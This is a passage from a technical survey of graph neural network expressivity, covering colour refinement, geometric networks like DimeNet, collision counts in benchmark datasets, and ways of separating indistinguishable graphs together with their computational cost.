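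Garg and colleagues defeat DimeNet by drawing the same two graphs on a cube. The two four-cycles become the edges of the bottom and top faces. The eight-cycle becomes a closed tour of the corners:

$$000 - 100 - 110 - 010 - 011 - 111 - 101 - 001 - 000.$$

One edge swap turns the first graph into the second, replacing the edges 000–010 and 001–011 with 000–001 and 010–011. All edges of a cube have the same length, and any two that meet form a right angle. So all the messages in both graphs are equal at every layer, and DimeNet cannot tell the graphs apart or decide the properties in which they differ, such as girth and diameter (Proposition 5). Adding port numbers does not help, because the alternating numbering of the four-cycles and the eight-cycle still works on the cube.

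The squares and the tour differ in the angles between the planes of adjacent corners. For an edge $u$–$v$, these are the plane through $u$, $v$ and the other neighbour of $u$, and the plane through $u$, $v$ and the other neighbour of $v$. The two planes coincide at every edge of a square. On the tour they coincide at four of the eight edges and meet at a right angle at the other four. Garg and colleagues therefore propose a network, H-DCPN, that adds the angles between such planes to DimeNet's messages and also uses port numbers. They offer it mainly to illustrate how to improve existing models, and note that it does not apply to graphs without a geometric interpretation.

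### A geometric version of colour refinement

Joshi and colleagues turned this kind of case analysis into a general test, the geometric Weisfeiler-Leman test (GWL). Each node has a colour and a record of the arrows to its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, and this record rotates when the input rotates. Two nodes get the same colour if some rotation or reflection turns one record into the other. Equivariant networks, which pass on vectors that rotate with the input, can distinguish only graphs that GWL can. A weaker test, invariant GWL, passes on only the colours and sets the same kind of limit for networks such as DimeNet that exchange only quantities unaffected by rotation.

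In both graphs on the cube, every corner has two neighbours at distance 1, with a right angle between them, so invariant GWL cannot tell the graphs apart. The full test can, after two rounds. In a square, the two walks that leave a corner by different edges arrive at the same corner after two steps. On the tour, the walks from 000 arrive at 110 and 101. The positions show whether two entries in the computation tree are the same node, information that a standard GNN lacks.

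Joshi and colleagues proved that invariant networks cannot determine the angles between planes, the volume of the box around a molecule, or the distance of an atom from the centre of mass. They also tested networks on pairs of chains that differ only in the directions their two ends point. Invariant networks failed whenever the chain between the ends had two or more nodes. Equivariant networks could succeed, but on longer chains they tended to need more layers than the theory requires, probably because they compress information from distant nodes into vectors of fixed size.

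These differences disappear if every node exchanges messages with every other node. Invariant GWL is then as powerful as GWL.

### Which networks separate all shapes?

A geometric network is complete if, for any two sets of points with different shapes, some choice of weights gives them different outputs. Two sets have the same shape if they differ only by a rotation, a shift or a change of order, and some authors also allow reflections.

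A message-passing network that uses only the distances between all pairs of points cannot separate some different shapes. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022) constructed examples in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* that such shapes are rare. A distance-only network can compute several weighted centres of the points, and if two of these centres lie in different places, it can use them as landmarks to locate everything else. It can fail only on highly symmetric sets, such as the corners of a cube, where all these centres coincide. Fewer than 0.1% of the molecules in QM9 and objects in ModelNet40 were even approximately that symmetric.

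Marking one point at a time, as Papp and Wattenhofer do with nodes, provides the missing landmark. Li and colleagues proved that a distance-only network with this addition is complete, and that DimeNet and its relatives SphereNet and GemNet can simulate it, so they are complete too. The theorem requires messages between all pairs of points, a sufficient fixed number of layers, and a sum that includes the neighbour $v$, which the original DimeNet leaves out.

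This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, whose DimeNet sends messages only along the edges of the graph. It also does not help with their two graphs, because both have their nodes at the same eight corners and differ only in their edges. Real molecules with different bonds normally have their atoms in different places. Decalin and bicyclopentyl, for example, have different shapes, so a complete network can separate them without a list of bonds.

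Completeness is also a poor guide to accuracy. On a benchmark of molecular motions, the distance-only network's error was on average 8.6 times that of the network with marked points. For the forces in aspirin, the error was 0.172 kcal/mol/Å with marked points and 0.486 with distances only. DimeNet, which can be complete, had an error of 0.355. Distance-only networks rarely fail to separate realistic shapes, so the improvement probably comes from something else. Li and colleagues suggest that generalisation may be the bottleneck.

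Passing messages between all pairs of atoms takes a lot of computation for large molecules, and sparse graphs are harder to handle. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026), a thesis that includes joint work with Nadav Dym, characterises when networks can separate inputs with generic positions, which exclude special coincidences such as the cube. Equivariant networks separate two such inputs whenever the graph is connected. Invariant networks can do so only if the graph is globally rigid, meaning that its edge lengths determine the whole shape. A triangle is rigid, but a chain of four atoms is not, because its ends can twist without changing the length of any bond.

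Other networks, including MACE and Tensor Field Networks, pass on more elaborate quantities than vectors. A quantity of order $\ell$ consists of $2\ell+1$ numbers that change together under rotation, so order 0 is a plain number and order 1 is a vector. Earlier proofs showed that these networks are complete if the order is high enough, without saying how high. *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds* (Hordan, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) proved that an order proportional to $n^2$ is enough for $n$ points. It also bounded the degree of the polynomials needed to separate all shapes of $n$ points. For 20 points in space, the degree must be at least 99, and 6,846 is enough.

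A month later, a different architecture made such high orders unnecessary for completeness. The network in Dym, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds*, keeps only plain numbers and ordinary vectors for each point. It works in four steps:

1. Each point computes a list of numbers from its distance to the centre and its inner products with all the other points.
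2. It uses these lists to form two weighted sums of the points' positions, which are vectors that rotate with the input.
3. The two vectors and their cross product serve as axes, and the point records the coordinates of all the other points along them.
4. A readout combines the records of all points without regard to order.

If the two vectors at some point are not parallel, the record in step 3 determines the whole shape. But in very symmetric sets they can be parallel at every point, whatever the weights. Dym and colleagues reduced these cases to a list that the mathematician John Leech published in 1957: regular polygons, regular polygons with two poles, and sixteen sets built from the Platonic solids, including the corners of a cube. They checked the sixteen by exact computation and found that the network can still separate them. They also proved that a slightly modified version of SEGNN,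 an existing network, is complete with four layers.

In experiments, the network separated all 21 pairs of shapes under each of 100 random settings of the weights, although the pairs were designed so that distance-only networks cannot tell them apart. But with layers only four numbers wide, the outputs for one pair differed by as little as $7.7 \times 10^{-12}$. After training, the network classified the pairs correctly in 129 of 210 runs at that width and in all 210 at width 32. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) notes more generally that completeness guarantees different outputs for different shapes but does not control how far apart the outputs are.

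### Graphs without coordinates

None of these results helps directly with a social network or a citation graph, whose nodes have no positions. We could assign positions by placing the $n$ nodes of any graph in $n-1$ dimensions so that neighbours are 1 apart and all other pairs are slightly farther apart, say 1.01. Two such sets of points have the same shape exactly when the graphs are isomorphic. A complete network that ran in polynomial time in every dimension would therefore give a polynomial-time test for graph isomorphism, and no such test is known.

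The proofs in three dimensions work because a few landmark points fix the position of every other point, and the number of landmarks needed grows with the dimension. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* cites results showing that networks that keep a vector for every group of $k$ points are complete if $k + 1$ is at least the dimension. For a graph of 20 nodes in 19 dimensions, the groups must have at least 18 nodes to meet this condition.

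A molecule can twist into many shapes without changing its bonds, and a complete network can give each shape a different representation. To predict a property of the substance from its bonds with such a network, a program first has to generate one or more shapes, and the prediction can depend on which ones it generates.

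## How often do indistinguishable graphs occur in real data?

Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in 1980 that colour refinement identifies almost all graphs, meaning that the probability that it separates a uniformly random graph with $n$ nodes from every non-isomorphic graph tends to 1 as $n$ grows. But it cannot separate regular graphs of the same size and degree, such as a six-cycle and two disjoint triangles, and such pairs exist at every size above six nodes too. The 2021 survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* also cites a 1982 result by Bollobás that colouring pairs of nodes identifies almost all regular graphs of any given degree.

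Random graphs are easy to tell apart because their nodes differ. If each pair of nodes is joined with probability ½, the highest degrees in a large graph are usually all different. After one round of colour refinement, the $k$ nodes of highest degree then each have their own colour and can serve as landmarks. Two other nodes are joined to exactly the same landmarks with probability about $2^{-k}$. For $k = 3\log_2 n$ this is $n^{-3}$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so we expect fewer than $1/(2n)$ pairs to agree. The second round therefore gives every node its own colour in nearly every large random graph. A third round records the colours of each node's neighbours, which determines all the edges. *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (2015) calls a graph "amenable" if colour refinement identifies it, and every graph whose nodes all end with different colours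 is amenable.

Real data resembles neither uniformly random graphs nor regular graphs. A uniformly random graph with 20 nodes has about 95 edges, while a molecule with 20 heavy atoms has little more than 20 bonds between them. Most molecular graphs are not regular.

### Large families of indistinguishable graphs

Indistinguishable graphs are rare among all graphs, but there are still enormous numbers of them. Bamberger proved this for the covers described earlier, which consist of $d$ copies of a base graph with the edges between copies rearranged. Let $r$ be the number of edges of the base graph minus the number of nodes, plus 1. A connected base graph with $r \geq 2$ has at least

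$$d^{\,r-2}\,\big((d-1)!\big)^{r-1}$$

different connected covers with $d$ copies. If colour refinement gives every node of the base graph its own colour, these covers are also non-isomorphic as graphs. The condition $r \geq 2$ matters, because a single cycle has $r = 1$ and its only connected cover with $d$ copies is a longer cycle.

Bamberger's experiment used a base graph with nine nodes and ten edges, so $r = 2$ and the bound is $(d-1)!$. Five copies give at least 24 graphs with 45 nodes each. Ten copies give at least 362,880 graphs with 90 nodes each, and no standard GNN can tell any two of them apart. The bound grows faster than any exponential function of the number of nodes, but 362,880 is still a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{1067}$ non-isomorphic graphs with 90 nodes.

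Bamberger then took three of the covers with 45 nodes, gave each its own class label, and trained five architectures (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, GAT and ChebConv) to classify them. With the same feature at every node, or with degrees as features, every network classified only one of the three graphs correctly, even though it had trained on all three. With random features or a unique identifier at each node, all five reached 100%. The results confirm the theorem, but the test used no other graphs, so it does not show that the networks with identifiers would do well on new ones.

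### All the connected graphs with eight nodes

For small graphs, a program can check every pair. The 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes form about 61.8 million pairs. According to *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021), colour refinement fails to separate 312 of these pairs, or about one in 198,000.

Regular graphs account for few of the 312 failures. Seventeen of the graphs are regular, and they form only 28 pairs with equal degrees. The other 284 pairs consist of graphs with mixed degrees, like decalin and bicyclopentyl. The problem looks smaller as a share of pairs than as a share of graphs, because the 312 pairs could involve up to 624 different graphs, or 5.6% of the collection.

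The same study ran networks with random weights on all the pairs, using each node's degree as its feature. It counted a pair as inseparable if the outputs for the two graphs differed by less than 0.001 in each of 100 runs.

| Model | Pairs not separated |
|---|---|
| Network that ignores the edges | about 293,000 |
| GCN | 4,775 |
| GAT | 1,828 |
| GIN | 386 |
| Colour refinement | 312 |

Degrees alone separate 99.5% of the pairs. GIN comes close to the theoretical limit, and its 74 extra failures may come from the threshold or from having only three layers. GCN fails on 15 times as many pairs as colour refinement, so on these graphs the choice of architecture matters more than the limit that all standard GNNs share.

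### Counts in benchmark datasets

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, counted collisions in eleven datasets commonly used to compare GNNs. Some of these datasets contain many isomorphic copies, which no method that ignores node order can separate. Zopf therefore considered only graphs without an isomorphic copy in the dataset, and calculated the percentage whose colour counts matched those of no other graph. In the table, round 0 means that colour refinement has not yet used any edges.

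| Dataset | Graphs | Round 0, no features | Round 0, with features | Round 1, with features | Round 3, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins) | 1,178 | 15.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 600 | 3.1 | 43.4 | 100 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 100 | 100 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 4,110 | 0.3 | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 4,127 | 0.3 | 57.0 | 94.9 | 100 |
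| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 0.9 | 25.0 | 32.3 | 96.3 |

The other five datasets are social networks without node features, and one round identified all their graphs. After three rounds, MUTAG was the only dataset of the eleven with any collisions.

Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) found matching numbers when they audited nine benchmarks in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*. The 188 molecules in MUTAG include 175 distinct graphs, which three rounds of colour refinement sort into 171 groups. Further rounds might separate some of the graphs that still share a group.

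A collision only harms a classifier if the two graphs belong to different classes, so Zopf also calculated an accuracy ceiling for each dataset by giving all graphs with the same colour counts the most common label among them. After three rounds the ceiling was at least 97.9% for nine of the eleven datasets. The exceptions were IMDB-B (88.6%) and IMDB-M (63.3%), which contain networks of actors who appeared in films together. Colour refinement did not cause these low values, since Subramonian and colleagues got exactly the same ceilings when they grouped the graphs by isomorphism. Only 387 of the 1,500 graphs in IMDB-M are distinct, and many identical graphs have different labels.

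Removing the node features lowers the ceilings only a little if colour refinement runs for more than one round. For NCI1, the ceiling without features is 85.2% after one round and 99.4% after three. For MUTAG, it is 96.8% after three rounds, compared with 100% with features. Part of the loss comes from molecules whose graphs become identical without the features, such as HCN and HNC.

### A larger set of molecules

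The datasets in these audits contain at most 5,000 graphs each, and larger collections offer more chances for a collision. In *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output*, Naik and Krishnan (2026) checked 232,191 molecules from MOSES, a collection of drug-like compounds, with atoms coloured by element and bonds by type. After colour refinement, none of the about 27 billion pairs of molecules had the same colour counts.

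This is the strongest evidence so far that collisions are rare among molecules, but the way the molecules were selected favoured that result. The model accepts a molecule only if at least one atom has a position in the molecule that no other atom shares. Decalin and bicyclopentyl fail this rule because every carbon in them has at least one equivalent partner. The rule excludes the most symmetric molecules, which are the most likely to collide. The model also rejects charged molecules and fused aromatic rings, such as those of naphthalene in its usual notation.

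Naik and Krishnan also searched all graphs with at most seven atoms and found six pairs of molecules that their rules accept but colour refinement cannot separate. One pair is 7-azabicyclo[2.2.1]heptane and dicyclopropylamine, both C₆H₁₁N. In each, a nitrogen is bonded to two carbons, each of those carbons is bonded to two more, and two bonds join the four outer carbons in pairs. These two bonds connect carbons on opposite sides of the nitrogen in the first molecule and on the same side in the second, where they form two triangles. A single colour-preserving swap turns one molecule into the other.

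These audits count collisions within one collection, not how many of its graphs have an indistinguishable partner elsewhere. A collection that contained decalin but not bicyclopentyl would show no collision, but a network trained on it would have to give bicyclopentyl the same prediction as decalin if it were later applied to that molecule. None of the audits reports the share of graphs that are not amenable, which would measure this risk directly and does not depend on which other graphs are in the collection.

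A low count of indistinguishable graphs in one dataset also can't safely be assumed for another, because datasets from the same field can differ a lot in structure. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of two molecular datasets a graph came from, using only structural measurements. They matched the graphs on number of nodes, number of edges and spread of degrees. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 58% for HIV and PCBA to 89% for BACE and PCBA, compared with 50% for random guessing.

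### Why node features help

Features split the nodes into more colours from the start, so fewer swaps preserve the colours, and none do when every node has its own colour.

Colour refinement cannot separate decalin from bicyclopentyl, but changing one atom in each can be enough to separate them. Replacing carbon 1 of decalin, next to a junction, with nitrogen gives decahydroquinoline, and the same replacement in bicyclopentyl gives 2-cyclopentylpyrrolidine. Each new molecule has only one nitrogen, so the nitrogen's colour after five rounds determines how many five-step walks lead from it back to itself. There are two in 2-cyclopentylpyrrolidine, one in each direction around the nitrogen's five-membered ring. There are none in decahydroquinoline, because both rings have six members and every closed walk has an even number of steps. Colour refinement therefore separates the two molecules.

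The position of the atom matters too, because a feature helps most when it breaks a symmetry. Dicyclopropylamine and its partner also contain a single nitrogen, but it sits at the centre of symmetry, and both molecules have the same number of closed walks of each length from the nitrogen.

In the extreme case, all the nodes of a graph have different features. In *What Functions Can Graph Neural Networks Generate?*, Fereydounian, Hassani and Karbasi (2022) call a function that assigns a value to every node permutation-compatible if renumbering the nodes renumbers the values in the same way. Every GNN computes such a function. Conversely, their main theorem shows that for every permutation-compatible function on graphs of a given size whose nodes all have different features, there is a GNN that computes it exactly.

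In their networks, every pair of nodes exchanges messages, and each message includes the weight of the edge between the two (an absent edge can have a special weight). Two rounds are enough to see why the theorem is plausible. In the first, each node collects the features of all other nodes and the weights of its edges to them. In the second, it collects these lists from all the other nodes. Because the features identify the nodes, it can combine the lists into a complete description of the graph, apart from the arbitrary numbering. It can then compute anything that does not depend on the numbering, such as the size of the largest clique.

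The theorem sets no limit on how much computation the functions inside the network need. Finding the largest clique in a large graph is hard, even when a single node does it internally. As with GIN, training may not find the right weights. If all nodes have the same features, the usual limit applies again, and Fereydounian and colleagues show that the network then cannot compute some permutation-compatible functions.

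Real datasets lie between these cases. The molecules in NCI1 have only 37 kinds of node, and most atoms in a typical molecule are carbon. In citation networks, each node is a scientific paper. Its features usually record which words the paper contains, and two papers rarely have the same features. Subramonian and colleagues found that one round of colour refinement splits the 2,708 papers of the Cora network into 2,693 groups, and an exact test for equivalent nodes gives the same number. In PubMed, colour refinement gives all 19,717 papers different colours.

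### Does the limit matter in practice?

Zopf concludes that the limited expressive power of standard GNNs does not hold back their performance on real data, and that researchers should not abandon architectures because of it. Zopf's training runs do show other problems. A one-layer GIN fitted only 57.3% of the graphs in REDDIT-M-5K, out of a possible 100%, and a one-layer GCN fitted 76.9% of those in NCI109, out of a possible 99.7%. Counts of small patterns, which capture information that colour refinement misses, identified only 17% of the graphs in NCI1, far fewer than one round of colour refinement with node features.

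The ceiling is a weak test, however. If all the graphs in a dataset have different colour counts, the ceiling is 100% whatever the labels are. A ceiling of 100% therefore means that a network could memorise the dataset, but not necessarily that it could learn the rule behind the labels.

Subramonian and colleagues found almost no association between the labels and the groups of isomorphic graphs, and concluded that telling graphs apart provides effectively no information about the labels. This inference also needs care, because their measure, adjusted mutual information, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If every graph is alone in its group, the measure is zero for any labels. Most groups in several of their benchmarks contain one graph, so we should expect a value near zero there.

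They also question whether colour refinement measures the right thing. It records only whether two graphs get different colours, not how different the graphs are, so two graphs that differ by one edge can end up further apart than two that differ by many. Of the 18 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, ten thought that expressive power includes giving similar graphs similar representations, and eight did not. A classifier doesn't benefit from separating two graphs of the same class, and in their experiments, the similarity of two graphs' GIN representations was a better indicator of whether they shared a label than the similarity of their colours.

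Subramonian and colleagues also conclude, from much the same counts as Zopf's, that the benchmarks are poor tests of harder tasks such as counting triangles and that the field needs better ones. Zopf's results support this. In DD, the features identify 99.3% of the graphs without the edges, and in MUTAG the features alone allow an accuracy of 93.1%. Such datasets can hardly show whether a network needs to recognise structure.

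Studies of the benchmarks themselves support the same conclusion. In a comparison on 26 datasets, von Moos and colleagues found that simple models often matched GNNs and transformers, and sometimes beat them. Some of these models received only the sum of each graph's node features, others the features after fixed rounds of aggregation without trained weights, and others a list of structural measurements. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the edges of many benchmark graphs were poorly chosen. In citation networks, for example, a paper's text may predict its subject better than its links do. In molecular datasets, flat graphs leave out the positions of the atoms, on which many properties depend. They cite work in which GNNs learned accidental patterns in the edges and did worse on new data than models that ignored the edges. They recommend that every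 benchmark report the score of a well-tuned model that uses only the node features.

On the common benchmarks, colour refinement distinguishes almost all non-isomorphic graphs, so a more expressive network that scores higher there probably does so for another reason. The limit may still matter for tasks that depend on rings or other structure that colour refinement misses. *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations* (Li, Großmann and Wolf, 2024) reports that a plain GIN failed on all 600 pairs in one dataset and all 400 in another. Those pairs were chosen for their difficulty, so the results don't measure how often such pairs occur in chemical or social-network data.

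## Which changes to the network separate these graphs, and at what price?

A standard GNN can't separate the six-cycle from the two triangles because its node vectors don't record whether two entries in a computation tree are the same node. Researchers have supplied this information by adding counts of small patterns to the features, keeping a vector for every pair or triple of nodes, or running the network on many altered copies of the graph. They have also described each node's position in advance, attached random numbers to the nodes, or randomly deleted and added edges. All these changes separate the six-cycle from the two triangles, but they take more computation, and with any fixed amount of computation, each still fails to separate some pairs of graphs.

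### Counting small patterns

The simplest remedy gives each node the number of triangles it belongs to as an input feature. That number is 1 for every node of the two triangles and 0 for every node of the six-cycle, so the graphs differ before the first layer. The triangles are counted once, before training, so the network runs at its usual speed. Larger patterns take longer to count, because a graph with 100 nodes has about 3.9 million groups of four nodes and 1.2 billion groups of six. Someone also has to choose which patterns to count. Triangle counts don't separate two four-cycles from an eight-cycle, since neither graph contains a triangle.

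The two-level network of Ai and colleagues gives the patterns a graph of their own:

1. A program searches the graph for paths, cycles and stars.
2. Each pattern it finds becomes a node of a second graph, with its type and its number of nodes as features. An edge joins two patterns that overlap.
3. One GNN runs on the original graph and another on the graph of patterns.
4. After each layer, every original node adds up the vectors of the patterns that contain it, and the network mixes this sum with the node's own vector in proportions that it learns.

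The six-cycle produces one cycle with six nodes and the two triangles produce two cycles with three, so the graphs of patterns differ. On seven common benchmarks, the two-level network had a higher test accuracy than GIN, which has the same layers but no patterns:

| Dataset | GIN (%) | Two-level network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 95.7 ± 3.4 |
| PTC | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 74.4 ± 4.8 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 ± 1.7 | 83.0 ± 2.1 |
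| IMDB-M | 52.3 ± 2.8 | 55.1 ± 3.2 |
| IMDB-B | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 79.7 ± 1.9 |
| COX2 | 83.3 ± 5.3 | 88.6 ± 2.7 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 79.9 ± 4.4 |

It also beat every other method in the comparison on five of the seven datasets. The exceptions were NCI1, where a classical method based on colour refinement reached 86%, and IMDB-M, where a classical method that matches subgraphs reached 63.3%. The gain on MUTAG is about one molecule in each test fold of 19. Greater separating power probably doesn't explain this gain, because colour refinement already separates nearly all the molecules in MUTAG. The patterns may instead help because they are useful features.

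According to Ai and colleagues, the search takes $O(n^3)$ time and memory if a factor of up to 1,024 is treated as a constant. Within those limits, it cannot find every cycle in a dense graph. If 20 nodes are all neighbours of each other, about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cycles pass through all of them. The search keeps only one path for each pair of nodes. Its choice of path can depend on the order of the nodes, so the output may too. This matters less for molecules, which have few cycles.

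### Vectors for pairs, triples and larger groups

We can colour ordered pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. A pair $(u, v)$ starts with a colour that records whether $u$ and $v$ are the same node, neighbours, or neither. Each round gives the pair a new colour based on the colours of $(u, w)$ and $(w, v)$ for every node $w$ in the graph. Two neighbours in a triangle share a neighbour, while two neighbours in the six-cycle do not, so one round separates the graphs. Some authors call this procedure 2-WL and others 3-WL, depending on their numbering convention, so "pair colouring" is the clearer name. Triple colouring and higher versions work the same way with longer tuples.

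PPGN, which counted triangles almost perfectly in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, is a neural version of pair colouring. It needs $n^2$ vectors and about $n^3$ steps per layer for a graph with $n$ nodes. For a molecule with 20 atoms, that is 400 vectors and 8,000 steps, compared with about 40 messages in a standard GNN. On the social network Pokec, which has 1.6 million users, PPGN would need about 2.6 trillion vectors.

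Pair colouring fails on strongly regular graphs, just as colour refinement fails on regular ones. In a strongly regular graph, every node has the same degree, any two neighbours have the same number $\lambda$ of common neighbours, and any two other nodes have the same number $\mu$. These numbers determine everything that a pair collects, so no round ever splits the three starting colours. The standard example is the rook graph and the Shrikhande graph, which both have 16 nodes of degree 6 and $\lambda = \mu = 2$. The nodes of the rook graph are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, with edges between squares in the same row or column. Its rows and columns form eight four-cliques, while the Shrikhande graph has none, so counting four-cliques separates the two graphs.

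Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, colours pairs of edges instead of pairs of nodes. Two disjoint edges form a four-clique when four other edges connect them. Each four-clique contains six such ordered pairs, so one round gives the exact number of four-cliques, which separates the rook graph from the Shrikhande graph. Yang also proved that this method separates any two connected graphs that colouring pairs of nodes separates, except for a triangle and a star with three leaves. The number of steps depends on the number of edges. The rook graph has 48 edges, so one round takes 110,592 steps instead of 4,096. Colouring single edges instead of single nodes, however, loses some distinctions that ordinary colour refinement makes.

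Larger tuples separate more graphs, but no fixed size separates all of them. Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved this in 1992 with what is now called the CFI construction. It replaces each node of a base graph with a small gadget that has two outer nodes for every edge at the original node. A symmetry of the gadget can swap the two nodes in an even number of these outer pairs, but not in an odd number. In the first graph, two parallel edges connect the facing pairs of neighbouring gadgets. The second graph is the same except that one of these connections is crossed. Symmetries of the gadgets can move the crossing to another connection but cannot remove it, so a procedure that examines only a few nodes at a time cannot locate the difference. For every tuple size, some base graph gives a pair that tuples of that size cannot separate. With a triangle as the base, one graph is two nine-cycles and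 the other is one 18-cycle, as *Scalable Message-Passing Quantum Graph Neural Networks in the Weisfeiler-Leman Hierarchy* (2026) points out.

Ai and colleagues state that their two-level network separates all non-isomorphic graphs that differ by one edge swap (Theorem 7). Some CFI pairs contradict this, since crossing a connection is a single edge swap. The network only looks for patterns of limited size, and colouring long enough tuples separates any graphs that such patterns can separate. That colouring fails to separate some CFI pair, so the two-level network fails on it too, though such a pair would be very large.

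### Many copies of the same graph

Marking one node at a time, as Papp and Wattenhofer do, separates the six-cycle from the two triangles after two layers. Other networks delete the chosen node instead, which turns the six-cycle into a path of five nodes and the two triangles into one triangle and a separate edge. Both results have two nodes of degree 1 and three of degree 2, so one layer is not enough. A second layer separates them because the two nodes of degree 1 are neighbours only in the graph with the triangle and the edge. Another option is to extract each node with its direct neighbours, which gives a three-node path in the six-cycle and a triangle in the other graph.

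A graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ such copies, which multiplies the time and memory by up to $n$. Small cut-outs need less time and memory but miss long cycles. In both a four-cycle and an eight-cycle, a node and its direct neighbours form a three-node path, so cut-outs must reach at least two steps away to distinguish the two cycles. However, *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) found that performance can fall as the cut-outs grow, perhaps because irrelevant nodes dilute the useful information.

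Wang and Zhang also cite a proof by Frasca and colleagues that the usual networks of this kind can separate only graphs that pair colouring also separates, so they cannot tell the rook and Shrikhande graphs apart. I²-GNN can separate some graphs that pair colouring cannot. It labels both a node and one of its neighbours in each copy, so it needs a copy for every direction of every edge.

### Positions computed in advance

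Positional encodings are extra features that describe where a node sits in the graph. One kind uses a random walk, which moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and records the probability that the walk is back where it started after one step, two steps and so on. In a triangle, a three-step walk can return by going round in either direction, with probability ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼. In the six-cycle, a walk can only return after an even number of steps, so the three-step probability is 0.

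Other encodings describe pairs of nodes. One example is the resistance between two nodes if every edge were a one-ohm wire, which for neighbours is ⅔ ohm in a triangle and ⅚ ohm in the six-cycle. Such numbers are computed only once, and each power of the adjacency matrix, or the inversion of one matrix, takes at most about $n^3$ steps. A standard GNN can then use them with almost no extra computation, but a transformer, in which every node exchanges information with every other, needs $n^2$ steps per layer.

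None of these encodings can separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. The number of walks of any length between two nodes depends only on the degree, $\lambda$, $\mu$ and whether the nodes are neighbours, so return probabilities, distances and resistances are the same in the rook and Shrikhande graphs. Eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix contain more information, but they are not unique, since multiplying one by −1 gives another valid eigenvector. The same graph can therefore get different encodings, much as it can get different port numbers.

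### Random node features

Giving each node a random number lets the network tell nodes apart. For example, if a node receives its own number back after three steps, it lies on a triangle. On graphs of any one size, a GNN with random real numbers can approximate every function that does not depend on the numbering of the nodes, because the random numbers are almost certainly all different. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* how much of this result still holds when a single trained network has to work on graphs of every size.

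A single output is random, so Nerem and colleagues study the average over all possible draws, which is the same for every numbering of the graph. In their example for the six-cycle and the two triangles, each node $v$ draws $x_v = 1$ or $x_v = -1$ with equal probability. Each of three layers then replaces every node's value with the average of its neighbours' values, which leaves node $v$ with a number $b_v$ between −1 and 1. The output is the mean of $|x_v + b_v|$ over all nodes.

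The number $b_v$ is a weighted average of the draws at the nodes where three-step walks from $v$ can end, so it lies between −1 and 1. Because $x_v$ is 1 or −1, $|x_v + b_v| = 1 + x_v b_v$. Draws at different nodes are independent and have mean zero, so only walks that return to $v$ contribute to the average of $x_v b_v$. The average output is therefore 1 plus the probability that a three-step random walk returns to its starting node. This gives 1.25 for the two triangles and 1 for the six-cycle.

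In practice, a program estimates the average from a limited number of draws. A general bound from Nerem and colleagues implies that about 3,700 draws per graph are enough to tell the two graphs apart with an error probability of at most one third. The bound holds for every network with the same sensitivity to its inputs, so this pair may need far fewer.

**From real numbers to a few colours.** Their main theorem applies to networks with a constant $L$ such that changing every feature by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, however large the graph is. Networks with fixed weights have such a constant if they use the mean for the readout and aggregate by mean or maximum, or by sum when the degrees are bounded. Suppose every random feature is rounded to the nearest of a finite list of values, or colours. If rounding never moves a feature by more than $\delta$, the average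 output changes by at most $L\delta$ on every graph. For example, with one random number between 0 and 1 per node and $L = 10$, rounding to 100 evenly spaced values changes the average output by at most 0.05.

The proof takes one line, and it implies that a network of this kind cannot keep using finer differences between its random numbers as graphs grow. For any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of colours is enough to reproduce its average output, so many nodes in a large enough graph must share a colour.

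Nerem and colleagues use this to construct pairs of graphs that need exponentially many draws to separate. Each graph has $k$ positions, each with two triangles on one side and a six-cycle on the other. A tree of CFI gadgets combines the positions into a final pair of nodes, and the two graphs differ only in which of these nodes has a marker attached. To separate the graphs, a test has to tell the triangles from the six-cycle at every position, because swapping the two sides at a single position has the same effect as moving the marker.

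With $q$ colours, the six nodes on one side of a position all get the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$. If this happens on both sides of a position, colour refinement cannot tell the sides apart, and that draw contains no information about the marker. A draw avoids this at all $k$ positions with probability $(1 - q^{-10})^k$, which shrinks exponentially as the graph grows. For an error probability of at most one third, any test based on colour refinement needs at least

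$$s \geq \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - q^{-10})^{-k}$$

draws for each graph, and the graphs have $20k - 5$ nodes. With two colours, a graph of about 200,000 nodes needs at least 5,800 draws, and one of about 400,000 nodes needs at least 100 million.

Adding colours helps far more than adding draws. With ten colours, the bound for the same two graphs is below one draw, so it no longer rules anything out. With $3n^2$ colours, all $n$ nodes probably get different colours, and a single draw is enough. But the number of colours then grows with the graph, and a network with limited sensitivity cannot make use of the extra colours. Nerem and colleagues conclude that no class of such networks can approximate every function on graphs of all sizes, even if no node has more than eight neighbours or no two nodes are more than two steps apart.

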